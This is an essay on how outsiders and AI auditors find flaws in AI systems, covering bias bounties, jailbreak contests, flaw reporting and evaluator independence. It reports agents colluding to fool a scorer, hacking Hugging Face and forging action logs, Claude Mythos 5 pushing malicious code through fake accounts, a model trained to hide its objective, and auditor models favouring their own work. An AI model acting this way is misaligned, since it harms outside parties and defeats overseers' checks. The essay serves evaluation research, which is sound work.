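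Users had also complained that the model cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. Twitter checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that about three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. This suggests a false alarm, but the sample was too small to prove it. If the model cropped 2% of women's photographs to their bodies, a sample of 100 would contain no such crop about 13% of the time.

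In May 2021 Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped. It had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, even if a model could treat every group equally.

### Outside researchers with a better sample

Users raised the alarm about Twitter's model, but measuring the gap required a large, controlled sample. Outsiders can sometimes put together such a sample themselves. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include enough people of each gender with lighter and darker skin. The highest error rate among the three companies' software was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

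Buolamwini and Gebru needed only black-box access, because they already knew the right answer for every photograph. The companies could have run the same test. A high average score can hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women if the test includes few of them.

Ordinary users have trouble establishing whether a system discriminates when it gives each person only one answer. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator investigated for about a year and a half and found no illegal discrimination against women. A journalist argued that the regulator's methods were too weak to settle the matter. The customers couldn't settle it either, because they had only their own cases and couldn't see the applications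 of people who had no complaint.

### A bounty for bias

Yee's study had covered only Black and white people, and she wanted a way for outsiders to report problems that her team hadn't considered. In the summer of 2021, Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first bounty competition for algorithmic bias. For a week, anyone could examine the cropping model and its code and submit an assessment of the harm the model might do. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports five prizes, from $500 to $3,500.

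The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, used another model to generate realistic faces with different features, then compared how the cropping model scored them. It gave higher scores to faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it was biased toward Latin script over Arabic and toward emoji with lighter skin.

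The competition drew only about 32 entries but found more kinds of bias than the thousands of tweets had. Entrants had the code, a week to work and a chance of winning money, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Kulynych's method would have been very hard to carry out by posting pictures one at a time.

Judging the entries was difficult. Most arrived in the last few hours, and Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to grade them all. Yee told Tech Brew that a security flaw either lets someone in or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful. The judges disagreed, and some of Twitter's staff favoured entries that weren't going to win. They added "honorable mentions" for important findings that had scored too low.

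The scoring rules gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Scoring rules can narrow a bounty hunter's search, just as instructions narrow a red team's.

In The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), Kulynych acknowledged that he hadn't had time to be rigorous. He thought it was better to find harms early with less rigor than to leave software in use for years while researchers collected proof. That makes sense if the company treats an entry as a lead to investigate, as Twitter did with Madland's complaint. He also warned that many harms come from a system's design rather than from mistakes. If a company designs an algorithm to keep people's attention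 and it spreads clickbait, the company may not consider that a bug.

### Paying for confident mistakes

A company can also pay a crowd according to how serious the flaws it finds are. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in *Beat the Machine* in 2011, using two models that detected hate speech or adult content on web pages. Advertisers could use such models to keep their ads off offensive pages.

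Checking pages at random is a poor way to find the mistakes that matter most to advertisers. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model misjudges 5% of pages, whether hateful or not. Someone would have to check about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the model had wrongly passed as harmless. Even at one cent per page, that would cost $200.

Attenberg and colleagues instead asked workers on Mechanical Turk to find pages that the model would misjudge. It took them several attempts to design the task:

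- In the original version, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers therefore let them see the model's verdict immediately.
- Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the model had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong. The researchers split the task in two, so that they could ask specifically for offensive pages the model had passed.
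- Finally, they tied the bonus to the model's confidence. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for a page on which the model was both wrong and certain. They earned less if it had been unsure.

For comparison, students checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of the model's confidence. This was a harder baseline to beat than a random sample, because it included more of the doubtful cases where models tend to be wrong. In the hate speech task, the model was wrong about 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the students' sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%.

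These figures probably overstate the crowd's advantage. Workers could see the model's output for a page before submitting it, so they could discard failed attempts, while the students' figure included every page they checked. A fair comparison would count errors found per hour or per dollar.

The two methods also found different kinds of error. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, while most of the errors in the students' sample were close calls. Attenberg and colleagues also trained new models on each set of errors. A model trained on some of the workers' errors did well on the rest, which suggests that those errors formed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on the sample's errors did poorly on the workers'. A company that used only one of the two methods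 would have missed much of what the other found.

The workers could do this because most people recognise hate speech when they see it, which isn't true of bad medical advice.

### Employees and bounty hunters in web browsers

The best direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from a study of security flaws in web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examines reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code for Google Chrome. Both projects pay outsiders for valid reports. The Chromium data start in 2008, the Firefox data in 2012, and both end in September 2022.

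| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| Reports from insiders | 13,137 (52%) | 4,229 (70%) |
| Reports from outsiders | 12,221 (48%) | 1,837 (30%) |
| Duplicate reports | 3,905 (15%) | 1,262 (21%) |
| Flaws in public releases that someone else also reported | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development releases that someone else also reported | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Outsiders' share of Chromium's reports rose from 39% in 2019 to 60% in 2021. None of these figures shows which side was better at finding flaws, because nobody recorded how many hours either side spent looking, and the insiders' reports include flaws found by automated tools.

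Insiders and outsiders reported different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that used memory beyond the space set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first of these flaws, but in different places. Insiders' reports most often concerned the part of the browser that speeds up JavaScript programs, while outsiders' reports most often concerned the part that represents the contents of a web page.

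Outsiders also paid more attention to the versions the public used. In Chromium, 79% of their reports concerned public releases, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. Outsiders reported more of the critical flaws in both browsers.

Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement the companies' own teams. The differences between the two groups were statistically significant, but with thousands of reports even a modest difference can be significant. Different averages also don't prove that one group would never have found the other's flaws.

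The low rediscovery rates are better evidence that an extra finder catches flaws others miss. In each kind of release, only about 4% to 12% of flaws had a second independent reporter. But these rates understate how many flaws a second person could also have found. Once a company repairs a flaw, nobody else can find it in the current version, and employees who can see an existing report have little reason to write another.

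Rediscovery was most common in the first few days after a report and then fell quickly. Atefi and colleagues think a small pool of flaws is easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. The easy ones are the most urgent to repair because attackers are also more likely to find them. A report has little value if employees would soon have found the flaw themselves, or if no attacker would ever have found it.

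Attackers are known to have used only 37 of the Chromium flaws and 18 of the Firefox flaws. These differed from the flaws bounty hunters usually reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of those that outsiders reported. Attackers most often exploited a Firefox component called XPConnect, which outsiders seldom reported on. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected public releases.

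Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies should pay hunters to look for the kinds of flaws that attackers use. This may be good advice, but the mismatch between the flaws hunters find and those attackers exploit is weak evidence for it. The numbers are small, and attackers prefer serious flaws in software that people use. When a hunter finds a flaw early and the company repairs it, attackers may never get to exploit it, so a successful bounty programme can create a mismatch.

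### How AI models differ from browsers

Much of this probably applies to the ordinary software around an AI model, such as its website and the tools it can use. It applies less well to the model's answers, for several reasons.

Anyone can read the code of Chromium and Firefox, whereas users of a commercial AI model usually see only its answers. Outsiders may therefore help less to find the causes of its flaws than they did with browsers. But they may help more to find its failures in unusual situations, because people use chatbots for a much wider range of purposes.

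Browser developers can usually reproduce a reported flaw by following the reporter's steps. But an AI model may give a dangerous answer once and a good answer the next ten times, so a single screenshot is little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

Companies also have trouble counting flaws in a model. If two people use different prompts to get the same forbidden instructions, they may have found one flaw or two. Browser developers can often tell whether two bugs are the same by checking whether one repair fixes both. Retraining a model can change thousands of answers at once, so the same check is less informative.

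### Public contests and AI bounties

The largest early crowd test of language models took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Over two and a half days, more than 2,200 people attacked eight models in more than 17,000 conversations, or about eight per person. The event showed that organisers can quickly recruit a large and varied group of testers, but participants had less than an hour per session and chose from set challenges.

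Humane Intelligence, which published a report on the contest, later launched a series of ten bias bounties. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict whether a prompt will cause a language model to produce a factual error, bias or misdirection. If the predictions are accurate, they could help a company decide which of a crowd's prompts to examine first.

Other bounties pay for one precisely defined kind of flaw. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version of the challenge to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

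Anthropic changed the system between the two tests, partly because the earlier version refused too many harmless requests, so the larger crowd may not explain the later result. That result does show that 3,000 hours without a successful universal jailbreak was weak evidence that none would work on the next version.

A narrow definition makes judging easier, because the model either answers all the questions or doesn't. But it gives hunters no financial reason to report other flaws, such as bad medical advice they notice while looking for a jailbreak.

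### The cost of sorting reports

Someone has to read every report, reproduce the problem, check whether it is already known and decide how serious it is, a process security teams call triage. Suppose a company receives 2,000 reports, but only 200 describe real flaws and 40 of those are duplicates. If each report takes half an hour to check, the staff need 1,000 hours to find 160 distinct flaws, or just over six hours for each.

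Now suppose the company doubles its bounty and gets another 2,000 reports, which contain only ten new flaws. Staff spend 100 hours on these reports for each new flaw they find. A company that tracked only the average staff time per flaw would notice this increase too late.

If five people independently report the same flaw, it is probably easy to find or affects many users, so the company should fix it sooner. But bounty programmes usually pay only for the first report, so the other four people are unpaid. Tech Monitor adds that organisers need a process for disputed reports, since people who believe they have found bias may be angry if the company disagrees.

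Triage can't find flaws that users don't recognise, such as the bad advice on pancreatic cancer. If a company receives no complaints about its medical answers, the answers may be good, or users may be unable to recognise the bad ones.

### A standard way to report flaws

People who do recognise a flaw may have nowhere to send it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems share the flaw.

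The proposal includes a standard report form. The finder identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds labels that help staff set priorities. For bad answers, the finder should also report how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, because a developer can do much more with "12 of 200 attempts" than with one screenshot.

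Finders also need legal protection. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need in order to measure how often a flaw occurs. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Companies should also accept anonymous reports and keep in touch with the finder during repairs, which is hard when they offer only a single email address, as many do. Companies whose bounties cover only security should consider including other kinds of flaws.

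The last part of the proposal is a central office, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, that would pass each report to everyone affected. A trick that works on one model often works on others, and many products contain a model from another company, so a finder can't know whom to tell. The office could also help time publication, because if a finder publishes a flaw after one company has repaired it, attackers can use it against companies that haven't.

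A central office would have its own problems. It would hold a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal, and it would need enough experts to sort reports from every field. If it were slow, companies would learn of urgent flaws later than they do now.

The form suits researchers better than ordinary users. Madland noticed an odd crop and posted a picture of it, but he might not have posted it if he had needed to measure how often it happened. A company that wants reports like his should accept rough complaints and have its own staff measure the problem.

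## What outside evaluators can see, and who can put pressure on them

Colin Madland didn't need permission to post an example of a bad image crop, but he couldn't inspect the model that produced it. Outsiders who want to explain a flaw usually need the builder to give them access, which the builder can later withdraw. An evaluator can have either access or independence without the other.

### What each kind of access reveals

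Outside evaluators need only black-box access to find many of the flaws that show in a system's answers, such as the accuracy gaps that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in facial analysis software.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't evaluate a system thoroughly if they can only query it and see its outputs. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may not know how, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing.

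An examiner who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model hardest towards a bad answer, instead of trying prompts one at a time. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the company built and uses the system, including its training data, code and internal test results.

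| What the examiner can see | Flaws this can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Wrong or harmful answers, gaps between groups | Bad advice on pancreatic cancer |
| Weights | Abilities and habits that training has hidden but not removed | A model that gives dangerous instructions after slight retraining |
| Training data and code | Leaked test questions, misplaced rewards | The reward behind OpenAI's goblins |
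| Logs of the model's actions and reasoning | What AI agents did, and why | The break-in at Hugging Face |

The private reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be especially useful, because sabotage can look like honest work to someone who reads only the answers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared this reasoning with what models told the user in cases where a model had already reasoned about sabotaging a task and then carried on with the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview's account to the user didn't match its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models.

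Deeper access matters less for some flaws, such as the gaps between groups in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's researchers tested the value of access by deliberately hiding a flaw in a language model (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained the model to aim for high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs grade badly.

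The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal its objective when someone asked about it. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

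Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had up to three days to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included questioning the model, searching the data and using software that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

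This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one team's failure is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the restricted team had a one-in-four chance of being that team. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. The data may have mattered a lot, because it contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A company that accidentally trains a model to pursue a bad objective won't usually have a written description of that objective in the training data.

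None of the teams had a reason to keep quiet about what they found, so the game tested access without testing independence.

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. They connected to the models the same way paying customers do, but each relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers.

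Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated users' harmful requests much more readily than it had expected. Every model except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their false statements but also made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but were also wrong more often.

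Rivals use tests the builder didn't write, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake like OpenAI's use of approval ratings in both training and testing. But neither company said which findings the other already knew about, so nobody can tell how many were new. Each company also knew the other was about to publish, which gave it a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be gentle.

The builder can also put pressure on a rival. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over what it called breaches of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety tests. A rival that depends on such permission is not entirely independent, even if the builder doesn't pay it.

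### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much deeper access than the rivals, but for a narrower purpose. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain how the attack on Hugging Face began. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some noticed they could leave each other messages in the shared store they installed software from. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

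No customer could have found any of this by sending prompts to a model. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers, where it counted about 17,600 automated actions, but not the reasoning behind it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the goal as stealing the test answers. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Locking up the answers would not have removed the motive to fool the scorer.

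Even logs can be false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions, so they looked for ways to forge it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents at some points ran one command while the record showed another. The forgeries were small, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which probably made the forgeries easier to catch. An auditor who had only the list of commands would have had more trouble detecting them.

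OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. They came back twice, first because they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data and then because the data was incomplete. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If they had accepted the first set, they would have based their conclusions on data selected by the company they were investigating.

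OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the whole incident, while the outsiders' 91-page report concentrated on about a week of it. The outsiders' scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. They could study in detail why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

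A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought these limits went too far, objecting that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and had to use AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model that had taken part. Another agreed that the restrictions were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more. The outsiders' report was more open than OpenAI's about the models' reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of it. Wijk and colleagues quoted it at length, although OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts.

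METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The wish to be invited again put subtler pressure on it. In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this concern affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent.

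Outside evaluators sometimes help uncover a flaw before they have read any evidence. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff then gathered transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic went on to scan about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have run this larger scan anyway, but staff found the fourth break-in because they were preparing evidence for METR.

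### Two accounts of a test that went wrong

AISI is a different kind of outsider because it belongs to a government and no AI company can cut its budget. In July 2026 it was testing how well several models could hack into a small simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

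Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, the model concluded that a machine in the simulated network downloaded software from a particular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's owners had no connection to the test. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the model submitted malicious code to the project and then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

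AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the incident | Designed and ran the test | Built the model |
| Scope | Mythos 5, with comparisons to other companies' models | The nine Mythos 5 runs, with comparisons to newer Claude models |
| What it added about the model | Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people | The fake accounts were "a severe form of dishonesty" |
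| What it added about the cause | The model often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated | Faulty instructions had put the intended solution off limits |

AISI's main contribution came from experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran it again and separately asked the model who its targets were. The model often attacked in situations that it described, when questioned, as real, which greatly weakens its excuse that it thought everything was simulated. A reader who had only the original transcripts might have accepted that excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so repairing Mythos 5 alone would not solve the problem.

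Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the transcripts of the nine runs and noted that the faulty instructions made the task very hard, perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. This doesn't excuse the attack, but it does affect how often to expect such attacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also typically started with impossible tasks.

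AISI and Anthropic each accepted some responsibility, although AISI could have protected itself by blaming only the model, and Anthropic by blaming only the test. AISI had already said in August that its design choices and settings had partly enabled the behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a serious failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended. Admissions against one's own interest are more believable than complaints about the other side, and here each organisation confirmed part of the other's account.

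They disagreed about why newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. The two explanations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), were better training and awareness of being tested. AISI (2026) found that the newer models also said more often that they were in a test. If test awareness explains the improvement, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. The question is hard to settle with replays, because every replay is a test.

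### Who chooses and pays the auditor

These cases show that outsiders can feel pressure, but not how much it changes what they report. The best measurement of that effect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year they also paid auditors according to accuracy.

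Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. Their factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to hear about it.

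Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently had the skill and access to take correct readings. The new system changed whom they had to please and whether anyone would check their work.

The experiment doesn't show how much each reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing a lenient auditor, central payment kept auditors from losing fees for being honest, and back-checks made lying risky. Any one of these might have produced most of the effect, or they might have worked only in combination. The accuracy bonus came later, but to the whole group at once, so comparing the two years can't cleanly separate its effect from other changes.

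People have proposed parts of this system for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they pick, and calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. A fund alone would copy only the central payment. If companies could still choose which evaluator to admit, evaluators would still have a reason to please them, and the Gujarat results don't show that changing the payment is enough.

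Back-checks would also be harder to arrange, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Back-checks would probably work best for results that someone else can repeat, such as a jailbreak or an error rate on a fixed set of questions.

### A standard for independent evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist covering independence, access and transparency. The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor holds in them, and must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks,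 meets the access terms by testing models in a state as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards.

The evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, another evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The evaluators know the work better than anyone, but they could overlook conflicts they have got used to, much as a programmer can write a test that contains her own misunderstanding.

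The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks this is what happened. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), he objects that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment. Someone who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years too, and one he cites goes back 48 months. In his example, an assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His evidence is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required.

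Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines, which let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

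He also criticises the treatment of family and friends, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the influence of future access. Wijk and colleagues support the last point, saying in a footnote that future access affected their decisions. Disclosure cannot remove this influence while companies decide whom to invite.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, about evaluators' financial and personal ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project directed him to AEF-1. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), had gone further than the standard. It calls for evaluators who do no other significant business with AI companies, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have funding that will continue even if their report is unflattering. The letter describes its list as incomplete and AEF-1 as only one example of what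 companies and evaluators need.

The letter doesn't close the gap over recent and future jobs, which looks like the easiest one to fix because the checklist could ask about jobs held in the past few years and any current job talks. Banning everyone with such ties would make qualified evaluators harder to find, since few people outside the leading companies understand the newest models. Disclosure would at least let readers decide how much weight to give a reassuring result.

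### Access and evidence

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. A company can admit evaluators and still choose their questions, select their data and edit their report. People who then hear that independent experts have examined the system may be more reassured than they should be. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators such as METR and AISI have already ended up helping the companies.

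Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, where an honest auditor sees too little to find anything. The Forum's letter therefore calls for the same access that a company's senior risk assessors have, including private conversations with staff. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from this access, but the auditing game suggests they are right to ask for it.

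To see how much each problem can matter, suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden objective and auditors never raise a false alarm. Three kinds of auditor examine a model and report finding nothing.

| Auditor | Chance of finding and reporting the objective, if there is one | Chance that the model has one despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access, free to publish | 75% | 2.7% |
| Deep access, but suppresses half of what it finds | 37.5% | 6.5% |
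| Black-box access, free to publish | 10% | 9.1% |

The honest auditor's clean report, based on black-box access, barely changes the original 10%, so it provides almost no information. The compromised auditor's clean report is somewhat more informative here, but only because of the figures chosen. If that auditor suppressed nine-tenths of its findings, its clean report would be less informative than the honest one. For a flaw that shows plainly in the answers, such as bad medical advice, the honest auditor might need no special access.

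Nobody knows these percentages for a real auditor. Companies or regulators could estimate the first by planting flaws, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how many the auditor finds. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could show how many findings go unreported.

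## AI systems as auditors

Testing human auditors with planted flaws is slow and hard to repeat, because each team needs days and can search a given model only once. An AI auditor can repeat the search thousands of times, so researchers have measured its successes and mistakes in some detail. AI companies now use models to test other models before release and to read their agents' activity logs. The same company often trained both the auditor and the model it examines.

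### Builder, specialist or outsider?

Suppose a company uses last year's model to audit this year's. The old model did not design the new one, though it may have written some of its code. But the two probably learned from much of the same text and from similar rewards. If those rewards taught both models that flattery makes an answer better, the old model will tend to approve of flattery in the new one's answers.

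An AI auditor knows some medicine, law and programming, which is more than most human examiners do, but it may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it examines. The company can show it any log or document, and it reads faster than any person. It has no salary to lose, but the company trains it, writes its instructions and decides who sees its report. It belongs no higher than the second level of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, with colleagues who answer to the same managers.

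Having an outside evaluator run the auditor helps, but only partly if the builder also made the auditor. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 5% of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

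They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But no human could have read that much in six days, so a human investigation would have been much narrower.

### Models that check their own work

A model's conflict of interest is greatest when it reviews its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare summaries of news articles, and the models favoured their own over those by people and other models. GPT-4 picked out its own work 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the preference grew stronger.

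A preference for one's own summary doesn't necessarily make a model miss errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the model's own unfinished answer said so. The "blind spot" is the share of corrections that disappear when the error moves into the model's answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on errors in its own answer ÷ success rate on the same errors in the user's message)

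A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own answers has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, so they were evidently able to correct many of these errors.

Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting a mistake halfway through an answer. Models trained to reason at length see many more such corrections, so the 64.5% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

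Tsui planted these errors, as Daneman and Stainton did with their students' essays. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and moved them into a user's message, the models caught a much smaller share, only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models in more realistic work, including writing code and handling company email. Each model rated an action either in a new conversation or in the conversation where it had taken the action. The models were often more lenient in the original conversation, especially when the work was bad. In the coding test, models ranked working code above broken code 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when they wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

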